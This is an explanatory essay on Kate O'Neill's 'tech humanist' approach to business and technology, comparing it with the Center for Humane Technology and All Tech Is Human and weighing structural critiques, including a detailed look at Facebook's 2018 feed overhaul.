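# Kate O'Neill and the tech humanism movement: influence and criticisms

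## Kate O'Neill and her case for tech humanism

Kate O'Neill is an American author, speaker and business consultant who works under the name "the Tech Humanist". Tech humanism is the view that people should judge and shape technology by what it does for people. O'Neill addresses her version of it to company leaders and asks them to align their business goals with good outcomes for people inside and outside the company. She founded and runs an advisory firm, KO Insights. In *Navigating AI's Impact on Leadership and Human-Centric Innovation*, a February 2025 interview with What's the BUZZ?, she said that most of her work is now writing, research and speaking, with some consulting.

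### Career and books

O'Neill has a degree in linguistics and first saw the internet in the early 1990s. The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein (2024) writes in *Tech Agnostic* that she later developed Toshiba America's first intranet and created the first content-management role at Netflix. She was one of Netflix's first 100 employees, according to her official biography in KO Insights' *Event Planner Resources*.

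O'Neill's firm, KO Insights, published *Tech Humanist* in September 2018, about a year after a blog post called "The Tech Humanist Manifesto". Her podcast, The Tech Humanist Show, followed in 2020, *A Future So Bright* in 2021, and *What Matters Next*, published by Wiley, in January 2025. Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers, put *What Matters Next* on its 2025 list of new management books. The KO Insights page for the book lists Google, Microsoft, IBM, Coca-Cola and the cities of Amsterdam and Austin among her "clients and audiences". That phrase could cover a year of consulting or a single talk, so the list is decent evidence that these organizations have listened to her, but weak evidence that they have changed anything.

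O'Neill's biographies differ on her role with the United Nations' AI advisory body. Electric Ladies Podcast's *What's a 'Tech Humanist'?* (2025) introduced her as an adviser to the "United Nations AI Advisory Board", which a listener could take to mean that she sat on it. Her speaker profile, eSpeakers' *Kate O'Neill*, correctly calls her "an invited attendee" at the body's meetings. The Secretary-General convened the 39-person group for a year from October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* names all 39 members, and O'Neill is not among them. More than 2,000 people contributed to the consultations behind the group's final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for humanity*, but taking part did not make someone a member.

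### Three kinds of remedy

Most of the dispute about tech humanism is over remedies. The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) mentions in passing the example of a care home that might use a robot as a caregiver.

One remedy is better design, where engineers build a robot that does not nag, trick or spy on the residents. Jack Dorsey meant this kind of repair when he talked of improving Twitter's "conversational health", as quoted in Pocket's *Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself*.

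Another is internal governance, meaning the rules, reviews and risk assessments that a company sets for itself. The robot's maker might hold a product back after a review, or the care home might decide that only a human should help residents wash. In KO Insights' *When Does Presence Become Permission?*, O'Neill asks for a team from across the company that approves AI systems before launch. The team should have the authority to delay a launch or halt a system already in use, and its members should be able to raise concerns without losing promotions.

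O'Neill's advice to companies is mostly about design and internal governance. Structural remedies instead change who holds power over technology or what firms may legally do. A parliament could ban robot carers for some patients, a court could make the manufacturer pay for injuries, a competition authority could break up the manufacturer, or the public could own the service. Tasioulas argues that both voluntary restraint and legal rules rest on ethical judgements. He quotes Kate Crawford, founder of the AI Now Institute, who wants people to "focus less on ethics and more on power", and he thinks her view of ethics is too narrow.

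### The argument

O'Neill starts from a premise that hardly anyone rejects. In *Tech Humanist Book Guide*, she describes humanism as the idea that human life is "valuable and worth respecting", and adds that it is not a political agenda or economic plan.

She then explains how machines come to have values. Her definition, which Epstein quotes, is that "we encode ourselves into machines", that anything people automate will spread, and that people therefore need to know what they are building in and spreading. This encoding can be routine. For example, a bank employee who writes the rule for which loan applications a human will look at is putting a judgement about who deserves attention into software. The software will apply that judgement even if the bank has never discussed it.

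Automation then applies the rule to millions of people, whether the choice behind it was thoughtful or careless. On the podcast AI-Curious, O'Neill used Amazon Go, Amazon's chain of shops without checkouts, to show how small constraints in a design can change people's behaviour over time as the design spreads.

Companies build and run most of the automated systems that people encounter day to day, so companies do most of the encoding. This reasoning leads to O'Neill's best-known line, "The future of humanity depends not on benevolent robots but on benevolent businesses." The line shifts attention from how machines might behave in the future to the current aims of their owners.

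If this is right, a company should examine its purpose before it automates, because afterwards the faulty rule has already reached everyone. O'Neill therefore proposes that companies align business objectives with human ones as closely as they can, so that human values scale along with the automated service. On the Electric Ladies Podcast, she described three parts: business objectives, human outcomes, and technology that amplifies the agreement between them. She warns against using technology to amplify the business objectives alone.

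O'Neill acknowledged on What's the BUZZ? that managing for profit and efficiency alone is "truly the easiest thing in the world" because the market rewards it. She argues that this approach harms companies later, through low morale, staff who leave, and customers who do not return after one bad experience.

Companies will keep making these choices, often ahead of any law, so a method that improves the choices does some good right away, even if companies are not already kind. The argument does assume that what is profitable overlaps heavily with what helps people, and that ignorance is a common cause of harm. KO Insights states the second assumption openly, saying that bad decisions "often happen" because leaders lack the right framework, not because they lack the will.

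Both assumptions are plausible for some harms and shaky for others. In the interview, O'Neill offers no figures and appeals instead to what anyone with long experience of business knows. The costs she lists come from staff and customers, who can leave. But a woman whose face appears in a sexualised deepfake may never have been a customer of the firm that made the image generator, and so cannot take her business elsewhere. O'Neill sees this problem. Writing about Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, KO Insights lists among the causes of harm a business model that profits from engagement whatever the damage, which a better framework would not obviously fix.

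### Her decision tools

O'Neill's books turn her argument into methods managers can use in meetings. The basic method is to decide on a purpose before choosing technology. TWiT's *From Silicon Valley Bubbles to Strategic Optimism* recounts that, on the show Intelligent Machines, she challenged the assumption behind the question "What's your AI strategy?" She suggests asking first what the organisation exists to do and for whom, and only then which tools would help.

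O'Neill also recommends weighing the harms of action against the harms of inaction. In *What Matters Next Book Guide*, O'Neill (2025) defines the first as damage from moving too quickly and the second as damage from waiting too long, and she warns that the two are hard to tell apart. Delay can feel like caution while a known harm continues. She applied similar reasoning when she deleted her account on X. People were using Grok on the platform to make sexualised images of women and children, up to 6,000 an hour at the peak, according to O'Neill. Even a dormant account, though it looked neutral, added to the user numbers that made the platform viable. She asked where the owner's decisions were heading, what her presence enabled, what the platform would have to demonstrate before she returned, and what she owed to the people it had failed to protect. She recommends that companies write down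 their answer to the third question before any crisis, because pressure in the moment will blur it.

O'Neill's Now-Next Continuum is a planning tool that treats the present and future as continuous, so that leaders do not have to choose between this quarter's problems and a distant vision. In *The "What Matters Next" Tools Intro Series*, she distinguishes transformation from innovation, which businesses often confuse. Transformation means catching up with changes that have already happened, such as new customer expectations, while innovation means working on problems that the market has not yet noticed. She recommends that companies use transformation to build a stable base and then innovate from it.

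A leader using the method describes the organisation as it is, the outcome wanted for the people involved (the "preferred future"), and what will probably happen if nothing changes (the "probable future"). Comparing the two futures shows where the effort should go. The leader then plans intermediate steps, each useful in itself, and picks signs that would show whether the plan is working. In one of O'Neill's scenarios, a factory under pressure to automate moves skilled workers in stages from the production line to quality control and maintenance, where their knowledge of the process becomes more valuable. She labels the scenario as an illustration and its benefits as potential, so it is not evidence that the method works.

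Strategic optimism, the idea behind *A Future So Bright*, means naming the harms, planning against them, and planning towards a stated good outcome. The speakers' bureau GSpeakers sells it in *Kate O'Neill* as optimism with "a firm reality check". O'Neill's usual example is climate change. In 2019 she led a panel at the UN's COP25 conference on how AI could help fight it, and on What's the BUZZ? she expressed the same hope but also demanded models that use less energy.

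Under O'Neill's principle of ethical acceleration, a company should move as fast as it knows to be safe, but no faster than it understands the consequences. Her slogan for this is "Move fast, but don't break humanity", a play on Facebook's old motto. Her book guide also describes the idea as moving at the speed of technology while keeping human values, and these two aims can conflict. A supplier may release a new model every few months while a hospital needs a year to learn how the previous one affected its patients, so the hospital cannot both keep up with the technology and wait until it understands the effects. In her post on Grok, O'Neill favors waiting. She puts governance ahead of speed and wants time for bias checks and for red-team testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

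### An illustration: the help line

Take an invented case, a retailer that wants to replace its telephone help line with a chatbot. The line receives 10,000 calls a week.

The managers first decide what the line is for. If it is meant to keep contact costs down, they will end up with a chatbot that is good at ending conversations. If it is meant to sort out problem orders, they will count problems solved and probably buy something different.

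One harm of action is that customers who are blind, upset or stuck with an unusual problem lose the person who could have helped. Clerks also lose their jobs, and the company loses what they knew about which products break. Errors spread further too. A clerk who misremembers the refund rule may mislead a dozen callers before a colleague notices, whereas a chatbot with the same mistake repeats it to everyone who asks, which is 500 people a week if one caller in twenty asks about refunds.

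Keeping the telephone line as it is also does harm, which is easy to overlook because nobody chose it. Callers wait forty minutes, and people who work shifts cannot call during office hours. The clerks spend their days reading out tracking numbers, and the good ones leave.

A retailer that took the exercise seriously might let the chatbot track parcels day and night, refer refund requests to a person, keep the phone number easy to find, and give one manager the power to switch the chatbot off if unresolved complaints passed an agreed level. That plan is better than a full replacement or no change, and the managers could easily have missed it by looking only at costs.

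But the test doesn't specify how much weight to give each consideration, so the retailer decides. Suppose the retailer finds that making its refund desk hard to reach saves more money than it loses in sales. Its managers would have a written record of the harm but no obligation to act on it. A structural remedy, such as a law giving customers the right to reach a human being, would create that obligation.

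### The Dublin keynote

O'Neill applied her case to work and skills on 8 October 2026, in her keynote at Learnovation, an annual learning summit in Dublin. "AI does not reduce the need for human skill, it concentrates its value," she said (Kitson, 2026, *Learning summit hears human judgement will become more valuable*). She said people do need to learn new skills, but she thought the "existential angst" about being left behind was "perhaps a little overwrought" and that AI companies with products to sell had hyped it. Kitson lists Google, Microsoft and IBM among the organisations O'Neill has worked with, so she was criticising an industry that includes some of her own clients.

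Her claim about skill is a forecast, and Kitson's account of the speech includes no evidence on wages or hiring. The forecast depends on human judgement staying better than the machine's where employers pay for it. The word "concentrates" is also compatible with job losses, since judgement could become more valuable for the people who keep their jobs while fewer people have such jobs. O'Neill was more guarded on the Electric Ladies Podcast ten months earlier, when she called it "anybody's guess" which jobs AI would displace next and expressed confidence in communication, emotional intelligence and good judgement "for the time being".

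## Humane-technology groups and the spread of the "tech humanist" label

Two non-profit organisations with aims close to O'Neill's started in 2018, the year she published *Tech Humanist*. The Center for Humane Technology leads the humane technology movement, which opposes products that exploit human weaknesses. All Tech Is Human brings together people in responsible tech, the broader effort inside and outside companies to reduce technology's harms.

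| | Kate O'Neill | Center for Humane Technology | All Tech Is Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Company leaders | Lawmakers and the public | People who work in responsible tech or want to |
| Funding | Talks, advice and books | Foundation grants and donations | Foundation grants and corporate partners |
| Diagnosis | Leaders automate before they have settled on a purpose | Companies profit from capturing attention and rushing products out | Too few people with these concerns work in technology, and they rarely work together |
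| Main remedy | Better design and internal governance | Liability and other laws, backed by changes in design and culture | A trained and connected workforce |

### From attention to AI law

In the early 2010s, Tristan Harris, a design ethicist at Google, began to worry about products that harvest attention. His presentation on the subject, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", went viral and launched the Time Well Spent movement. He founded the Center for Humane Technology with Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando. According to the Center's *About Us*, its work has always been about incentives. A social media company earns more the longer people stay, so its designers get better at keeping them there, whether or not anyone means harm. The Center thinks similar incentives drive generative AI, and it extended its work to AI in the 2020s.

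Harris was already asking for legal change in April 2019, when he spoke to about 300 people at a jazz hall in San Francisco. Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* reports his argument that change could come far faster if the law made Google and Facebook pay for the harms their products cause. He also said companies struggle to reform separately because "the one that does it first will just get killed" by competitors with fewer scruples. For example, if a video app stopped playing the next clip automatically, its users might go to bed twenty minutes earlier, and its advertisers might move their money to an app that still keeps people up.

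Harris's point, though not aimed at O'Neill, is a problem for anyone who advises companies one at a time. O'Neill usually answers that a company that neglects people will later lose staff and customers. An advertising business may never suffer those losses, because it sells the attention that harms its users. Roger McNamee, an adviser to the Center, told Axios that the business models of Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon were "pretty well baked into the problem".

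O'Neill did not leave everything to companies either. KO Insights' *Press*, her firm's list of media coverage, includes an article from the same month in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de S. Paulo, headlined with an expert's call for inspection of algorithms and regulation of technology companies. She and Harris seem to differ more in their daily work than over whether law is necessary.

By 2024 the Center had turned Harris's demand that firms pay into a proposal for legislators. In *Policy in Action*, it explains that its liability framework would treat AI as a product, and manufacturers can owe damages for a product's unsafe design or missing warning. AI companies have argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech, and a court that agreed would have much less reason to ask whether the design was safe.

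The framework also gives developers limited protection from liability if they meet its standards for managing risk and are open about what they did. A review before launch, of the kind O'Neill recommends, could therefore help a developer in court if it met those standards.

On 29 September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a similar bill, the AI LEAD Act. The Center endorsed it in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when one causes harm, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could all sue. *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, points out that the bill may be unfair because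 it would let people sue over harm that happened before it became law.

The Center's *The AI Roadmap*, from 2026, has seven principles. Some, such as designing for human well-being and not automating away meaningful work, would fit into one of O'Neill's keynotes. Others call for more than any single company could do. The Center wants countries to agree on limits to AI and the public to have a say over technology that a handful of firms now control.

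Pete Furlong, a policy analyst at the Center, described how the plan should work in the April 2026 podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. Changing norms build public demand for laws, laws make companies answer for their designs, and safer products change what people expect. Harris put more weight on the laws, saying in the same episode that they would "ultimately" be necessary because each company fears losing to less restrained rivals. He had described the same problem in 2019 and was now applying it to AI.

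The Center for Humane Technology's *AI Legislative Guide* calls for mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. It also suggests tax breaks for companies that keep and retrain their workers.

The Center's achievements are harder to assess. It cites a 2024 Senate hearing as a sign of momentum. At the hearing, two former industry insiders, Helen Toner and David Evan Harris, recommended clearer liability for AI companies, but they may well have reached that view without the Center's help.

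### All Tech Is Human

All Tech Is Human, founded by David Ryan Polgar, focuses more on who builds and oversees technology. The group says its online community has more than 10,000 members in over 100 countries. It wants to create a pipeline of people trained for responsible-tech jobs. Its *250 Voices in Responsible Tech* lists participants from the Center for Humane Technology alongside people from Twitter, TikTok, Google and Microsoft.

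I would expect this to help most where companies do harm because nobody in the room noticed it.

It helps less with the competition Harris describes, because a company that employs a well-trained safety manager may still have rivals that don't.

The organisation's recent events have moved towards enforcement. The theme of its Responsible Tech Summit in 2025 was "centering humanity in our tech future". At the New York summit on 29 October 2026, the theme was "From Principles to Power: Embedding Accountability in the AI Era", according to All Tech Is Human's *Responsible Tech Summit 2026* (2026). One panel discussed how to turn evaluations of AI into enforceable standards. The panellists included the New York legislator Alex Bores and Cathy O'Neil, a critic of harmful algorithms who is not to be confused with Kate O'Neill (All Tech Is Human, 2026). A conference theme is not binding, but this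 one shows that people in the field have grown less satisfied with voluntary principles.

Funding may explain some of the differences in tone. The Ford Foundation gave the Center $500,000 between 2020 and 2022, according to its *Center for Humane Technology*. The Packard Foundation's *Center for Humane Technology* (2025) lists another $600,000 over three years. Ford was also one of four philanthropic funders of All Tech Is Human named in CT by the Numbers' *All Tech Is Human Earns $650,000 in Grant Funding*. But All Tech Is Human also takes corporate support, and it thanked Mastercard and Pinterest in its *Responsible Tech Summit Recap* for making the 2025 summit possible.

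O'Neill depends more directly on business than the Center does. The Center loses no customers by telling a senator that AI companies should pay for the harm they do, but a consultant who says so to a client's board risks losing the client. O'Neill has taken some such risks, as in her Dublin speech. Being a consultant also presumably gets her into meetings that the Center would not be invited to.

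### One label, several meanings

O'Neill posted "The Tech Humanist Manifesto" on her blog around 2017. Gary Matsushita, a vice president of the Computer History Museum, wrote that its central idea had "resonated deeply" in the museum's plans for what to present and debate. O'Neill's firm, KO Insights, chose to publish his testimonial on its page promoting the book *Tech Humanist*. The same page uses "tech humanist" for a new model of business leader who looks beyond profit and loss to how the company's technology affects people.

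In 2018, the critics Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel used the term differently. In the essay that Pocket reprinted, they applied "tech humanism" to the Center for Humane Technology and to powerful people in the industry who had begun to use similar language, such as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Evan Spiegel, the chief executive of Snap, who had warned about "mindless scrambles for friends". Tarnoff and Weigel thought this kind of reform would leave corporate power untouched. They were not criticizing O'Neill, and they were writing six years before the Center released its liability framework.

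Greg Epstein gave the label a religious meaning in *Tech Agnostic*. He argues that technology has become the world's most powerful religion and needs a reformation, and he offers tech humanism as the alternative, with O'Neill as his model. For Epstein, humanism is a nonreligious tradition that serves its followers much as a religion does. O'Neill's life suits his argument, since she grew up Catholic and lost her faith after the pope declared that the Church would never ordain women. Her business clients sense that some of their technology is becoming inhumane but don't know what to do about it. Epstein likens them to agnostics who didn't know where to turn before finding a positive answer in humanism. He says that her approach "can be a lifeline" for these clients, though this is his judgement of what she offers and doesn't show what any client did with it.

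Epstein also links O'Neill indirectly to the Center, because he discussed his book with Raskin on the Center's podcast, in the episode *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"*. His appearance is not evidence that O'Neill and the Center have worked together.

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, gave a very similar name to his defence of material progress, the "Techno-Humanist Manifesto", which he began publishing in instalments in 2024. He argues that science, technology and industry are good because they improve human life, and that people should want much more of them. O'Neill also judges technology by what it does for people, but she mostly warns managers about careless automation, while Crawford is more worried that society will lose its ambition. Their views are closest where O'Neill writes about the harms of inaction.

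Microsoft has taken up the word "humanist" too. In June 2026 it published *People & Technology* (2026), the first issue of a magazine called The Humanist Review. In it, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes about AI and moral character, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik writes about what children can do that AI can't. Another philosopher, Pak-Hang Wong, draws on Confucianism in an article subtitled "From human control to human becoming".

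Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, also from 2026, is a code for AI models that puts human control first. O'Neill puts her hopes in benevolent businesses rather than benevolent robots, so the code deals with the half of the problem that she considers less important. A podcast biography of O'Neill lists Microsoft as a client, but that is no evidence that she influenced its use of the word "humanist," which people were applying to themselves centuries earlier.

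These uses differ enough that a company could meet the demands of any one and still fail the others. If a company planned to sell a companion chatbot to lonely adults, O'Neill would ask its managers what the chatbot is for and how it would affect users' existing friendships. The Center would want an injured user to be able to sue over a dangerous design, whatever the managers had decided. Microsoft's principle of human control would apply to whether a person could correct the chatbot or switch it off.

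### How far O'Neill's influence goes

O'Neill has reached a large audience, most notably during the ten-year challenge of January 2019, when people on social media posted pictures of themselves taken ten years apart. She pointed out, first on Twitter and then in Wired, that such pairs could help train facial-recognition software to handle ageing. Her tweets went viral, according to TWiT's *Triangulation 392* (2019).

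Nine of the 25 different items on KO Insights' list of her media highlights have headlines about the challenge. All nine appeared within four weeks, in outlets including The New York Times, The Atlantic and Slate. So more than a third of the coverage that her own firm selected came from one short episode, and it concerned a privacy risk, not the alignment of business and human goals. Some readers probably thought twice before posting, but the coverage is no evidence that Facebook or anyone else changed how they handled photographs.

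Management specialists have also noticed her. According to a speakers' bureau biography, she was on the 2020 Thinkers50 Radar, a list of thinkers to watch, and according to her author biography on AbeBooks, she entered the main Thinkers50 ranking in 2025. Both texts are promotional, but if they are accurate, she rose from promising newcomer to established name in five years, at least among people who follow management ideas. The ranking measures reputation, so it doesn't show whether companies have acted on her ideas.

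The podcast biography calls Google, IBM, Microsoft and the United Nations O'Neill's clients. Some of them may only have heard her speak, since the speakers' bureau biography refers to her "clients and audiences".

Proof that O'Neill influenced a company's conduct might be a statement from the company that it delayed a product, restored a human help line or dropped a feature after working with her. Ideally, someone outside the company would confirm it. Matsushita's testimonial comes nearest, since he describes an institution's plans, but he names no exhibition or event that the museum changed. Advisers often work under confidentiality, so she may have had effects that nobody has published. The evidence so far supports a claim about her reach, but her effect on companies remains unknown.

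### Is the idealism fading?

Even well-known tech humanists need executives who will listen, and the journalist Jonathan Weber thinks Silicon Valley now has fewer of them. In *'Change the World' idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, a May 2026 Fortune essay, he argues that the industry's leaders are abandoning "inclusive humanist values" for nationalism and harsh competition. Weber edited The Industry Standard, a magazine about the internet economy, during the dot-com boom. He does not mention O'Neill, but he regrets the loss of a belief close to hers, that entrepreneurs could succeed in business and also do good.

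Weber's main example is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" lists "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the ideas of the enemy. Andreessen's firm had spent more than $115 million on the midterm elections by the time Weber wrote. Weber adds that technology companies quickly dropped their commitments to diversity after the 2024 election, and that military technology, which start-ups long avoided, now attracts more venture capital than any sector except AI.

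Parts of the essay rest on impressions, such as empty pavements and young founders who talk only about money. Weber is also fond of the period he is defending, though he admits that many of its high-minded aspirations were "empty talk" and that the internet giants have arguably done at least as much harm as good. The old idealists he describes opposed regulation under the rallying cry "hands off our internet", a position far from that of the Center for Humane Technology.

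Weber's examples of broken commitments matter most for O'Neill, because a company that adopts humane policies voluntarily can also drop them, and he describes companies doing so within months of a change of government. Microsoft's humanist magazine, which appeared a few weeks after his essay, offers weaker evidence for optimism, since a magazine is cheap to publish and Weber's examples are of companies changing their policies and spending their money.

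## The criticism that humanising technology leaves corporate power untouched

Weber regrets that Silicon Valley is losing its idealism, but Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel argued in 2018 that this kind of idealism could help the industry's biggest companies keep their power. Their Guardian essay criticises the Center for Humane Technology and does not name O'Neill, so anyone who uses the argument against her has to show that it applies.

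### The argument about human nature

Tarnoff and Weigel credit the Center with exposing manipulative design. They object to its aim of "aligning" technology with humanity, because they think the two have never been separate. Human ancestors made tools before they were fully human, and Tarnoff and Weigel cite research suggesting that the hand evolved to handle stone tools. New tools weaken some abilities and strengthen others, as when people lose their handwriting and learn to type. They conclude that human nature cannot be a stable standard for judging tools if it keeps changing along with them.

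They also think anyone who claims to know this standard gains authority over everyone else. They quote Tristan Harris saying "We have a moral responsibility to steer people's thoughts ethically", and they dislike his comparison of Snapchat to cigarettes because people don't vote on how to treat a disease. Their counterexample is an autistic boy who stares at a screen because it helps him tolerate being surrounded by people. A designer who cut his screen time for his health would be hurting him.

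The example is a good warning against crude rules, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that human nature can't guide anyone. Readers side with the boy because they see that he needs relief from distress, which is a judgement about what is good for a person.

### The argument about ownership

The essay's political argument does not depend on its claim about human nature. Tarnoff and Weigel argue that a few billionaires own the systems that shape people's social and civic lives, and run them for profit. On this view, surveillance, fake news and miserable conditions in Amazon's warehouses exist because they are profitable. A better design leaves the same owners in control, and they can drop it or find a more profitable version.

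Tarnoff and Weigel say tech humanists "personalise and depoliticise" the problem. The Center for Humane Technology was advising people to turn their phone screens grey and asking engineers to design with compassion, but Tarnoff and Weigel argue that the real issue was who gets to make decisions about technology. They do not accuse the Center of bad faith, but they think it gave companies a way to calm the public without giving up any wealth or control.

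Their own remedies are structural:

- antitrust law and taxes, to shrink the largest companies
- rules on how companies collect and use personal data, like the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which was about to take effect
- public or co-operative ownership, such as a worker-owned Uber or a user-owned Facebook

They also suggest making companies pay for the data they extract. Their example of public ownership is Chattanooga, Tennessee, where they say a publicly owned internet provider gives better service at lower cost than private firms. This is a fair example for broadband, but a broadband provider doesn't have to choose which posts a subscriber sees first, and much of the trouble with social media comes from that choice.

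The claim that harms would not exist if they weren't profitable is too strong, since people also spread lies out of conviction or for fun. Tarnoff and Weigel were also a little unfair to the Center. In spring 2018 its website already listed political pressure as one of its four lines of action, according to *The Tech Backlash We Really Need* in The New Atlantis, and the Center has since drafted a liability framework for AI.

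### Facebook and "time well spent"

Tarnoff and Weigel's main example is Facebook. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg adopted the phrase "time well spent", the name of Harris's earlier campaign, and said the site would favour contact between friends over passive viewing. At the end of that month Facebook (2018) announced that it had already made changes that cut use by roughly 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg put the fall at roughly 5% on the company's earnings call. The site had 1.4 billion daily users, so the cut averaged about two minutes a day per user.

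Tarnoff and Weigel saw this as a business plan. Facebook can learn how close two people are from their messages and comments to each other, which helps it choose what to show them and which advertisements to sell. An hour of chatting could be worth more to the company than an hour of viral videos. They compared Facebook to nineteenth-century factory owners who could not lengthen the working day any further and so got more work out of each hour. They cited Facebook's revenue of $11.97 billion in the first quarter of 2018, nearly $600 million above Wall Street's estimates, as a sign that the plan was working.

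The revenue is weak evidence for this. Facebook reported that it was 49% higher than a year earlier, but year-on-year growth had already been 47% in the previous quarter. Without the effect of exchange rates, growth slowed slightly, from 44% to 42%. The lost hours came from showing fewer viral videos in late 2017, not from the overhaul of the News Feed, the scrolling page of posts at the centre of the site, which Facebook had not yet announced, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*. Facebook's revenue kept growing despite the lost hours, but these figures don't show whether it gained by losing them.

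Better evidence about the overhaul came three years later from internal documents. In the Wall Street Journal investigation *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found that Facebook did have a business motive, though not quite the one Tarnoff and Weigel had described. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

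Facebook responded by ranking posts on "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. An internal points system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and thirty for a significant comment, with multipliers that depended on how the people were connected. This system rewarded posts that started arguments. One BuzzFeed post about things white people say drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all of them had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multiplier.

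The overhaul did some good. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful, and Hagey and Horwitz report that comments fell more slowly even as total time on the site went down. But Facebook's own data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshared posts was giving angry voices more prominence. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

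Parties and publishers have an obvious interest in blaming an algorithm for their own behaviour. Facebook also defended itself by arguing that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media, as reported in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that a ranking formula caused those divisions, but it doesn't address the narrower claim by Facebook's researchers that the formula rewarded outrage.

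The researchers also found a partial fix. The formula boosted posts that it predicted long chains of people would share or comment on, and early tests showed that reducing this boost limited the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for civic and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed extending it. She wrote to colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to testing, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Facebook did not say it was expanding tests of a similar change for political content until August 2021.

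Tarnoff and Weigel were wrong to predict that the changes would be superficial. The overhaul was large enough to alter how political parties wrote, and a further adjustment undid some of the damage, so design matters. But they were right about power, because the company had found a fix and one man, who did not want to lose engagement, decided whether nearly three billion people got it.

The case is also awkward for O'Neill because Zuckerberg justified the overhaul in terms close to hers, saying it would be "good for our community and our business over the long term too". She could fairly answer that Facebook never aligned the community's interests with its own, since it counted comments and called the total meaningful. That answer works for 2018, but by 2020 the managers had been told about the harm and had a tested remedy available, so their problem was not the lack of a better framework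 for thinking about it.

### Sacasas and the missing consensus

L. M. Sacasas, who writes about technology and ethics, has a different objection. In *Why We Can't Have Humane Technology*, a March 2018 post on his blog The Frailest Thing, he argued that attempts to make technology humane will fail because "there is no robust public consensus about either human flourishing or ethical norms". Technology spreads easily where people have no shared idea of the good life, and its spread makes such an idea harder to form. Small communities may still have one, but they are much too small to govern systems that cross countries and cultures.

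Sacasas opens with a list of eleven recent pieces on ethical and humane technology, including "The Tech Humanist Manifesto". This is almost certainly O'Neill's blog post, since the title is identical and Jason Crawford's similarly named series came years later. Sacasas doesn't discuss the manifesto separately, but he offers it as an example of the trend he doubts, which is a more direct reference to O'Neill than any Tarnoff and Weigel make.

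He made this criticism of the Center in The New Atlantis, asking who "we" are when it writes about "how we want to live". He supports regulation where it would bring fairer results, but thinks it can't address the deepest effects of technology. Even if lawmakers settled every dispute over privacy and political advertising, social media would still shape how people argue and what they expect of a community.

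The philosophers Lucci and Osti make a more general version of this criticism in the Journal of Responsible Technology. They draw on Martin Heidegger's idea that every humanism relies on "an already established interpretation" of nature, history and the world. On this view, someone who asks for human-centred technology has already decided what a human is.

Taken at full strength, the objection would rule out too much, because countries often pass laws without agreeing on the good life. A Catholic, a Marxist and a libertarian can agree that an app shouldn't trick a widow into a subscription she can't cancel, and such a minimal standard is enough to condemn much of what technology companies do. But it can't settle how many hours a teenager should spend online, or whether a chatbot can be a friend. On those questions, Sacasas seems to be right that "humane" means different things to different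 people.

The Frailest Thing's *Cyborg Discourse is Useless* replies directly to Tarnoff and Weigel. It mostly agrees with them about power, calling them "almost certainly right" that humanist reforms taken up by someone like Zuckerberg could leave the industry stronger. But it rejects their argument about human nature. It argues that we can still ask whether a phone suits people as they are now, even though the human hand changed over many millennia. It adds that Tarnoff and Weigel rely on a theory of human nature themselves when they call humans "essentially technological".

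Sacasas then asks what would happen if a publicly owned Facebook were just as bad for politics, or if most people were happy to trade their data for convenience. Tarnoff and Weigel's essay does not offer a good answer. A user-owned Facebook would still have to decide how many points a comment is worth, and its members might vote for the feed they find hardest to stop using. Ownership would change who could overrule the managers when a team like Stepanov's proposed a fix, but the owners would still need some idea of what is good for people to use that power well.

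### The same critique applied to AI law

*AI Policy for Whom?*, a 2025 conference paper by Ericson, Carli and colleagues, makes the structural case against AI policy. It criticises the European Union's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles for putting growth and innovation ahead of justice and collective welfare. It argues that such policies treat people as rational individuals who can look after themselves once they have been told the risks.

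Tarnoff and Weigel had cited the GDPR as a model for restraining companies, but Ericson and colleagues think its reliance on consent is unworkable, because hardly anyone can follow what a complex AI system does with their data. One person's consent can also help a company profile other people who never agreed.

They are equally sceptical of fines, which a large company can treat as a running cost. They want authorities to be able to suspend a harmful system, order a redesign or bar the supplier from public contracts. They also want workers and citizens to have the right to contest and halt systems that affect them, and unions to bargain over AI.

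The paper also gives reasons to be wary of the state. Ericson and colleagues point out that the AI Act exempts police, migration and national security authorities from some of its limits. They also describe how COMPAS, a risk-assessment tool that a private company marketed to the criminal justice system as a way to reduce bias, reproduced racial bias. Their answer is democratic control, but they also want the state to plan more and take on more responsibility, and those aims can conflict when the state is the one using the system. They argue from legal and political theory rather than from results, so they are more convincing about the gaps in current law than about how well an "explicitly anti-capitalist" policy would work.

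### "Not a political agenda"

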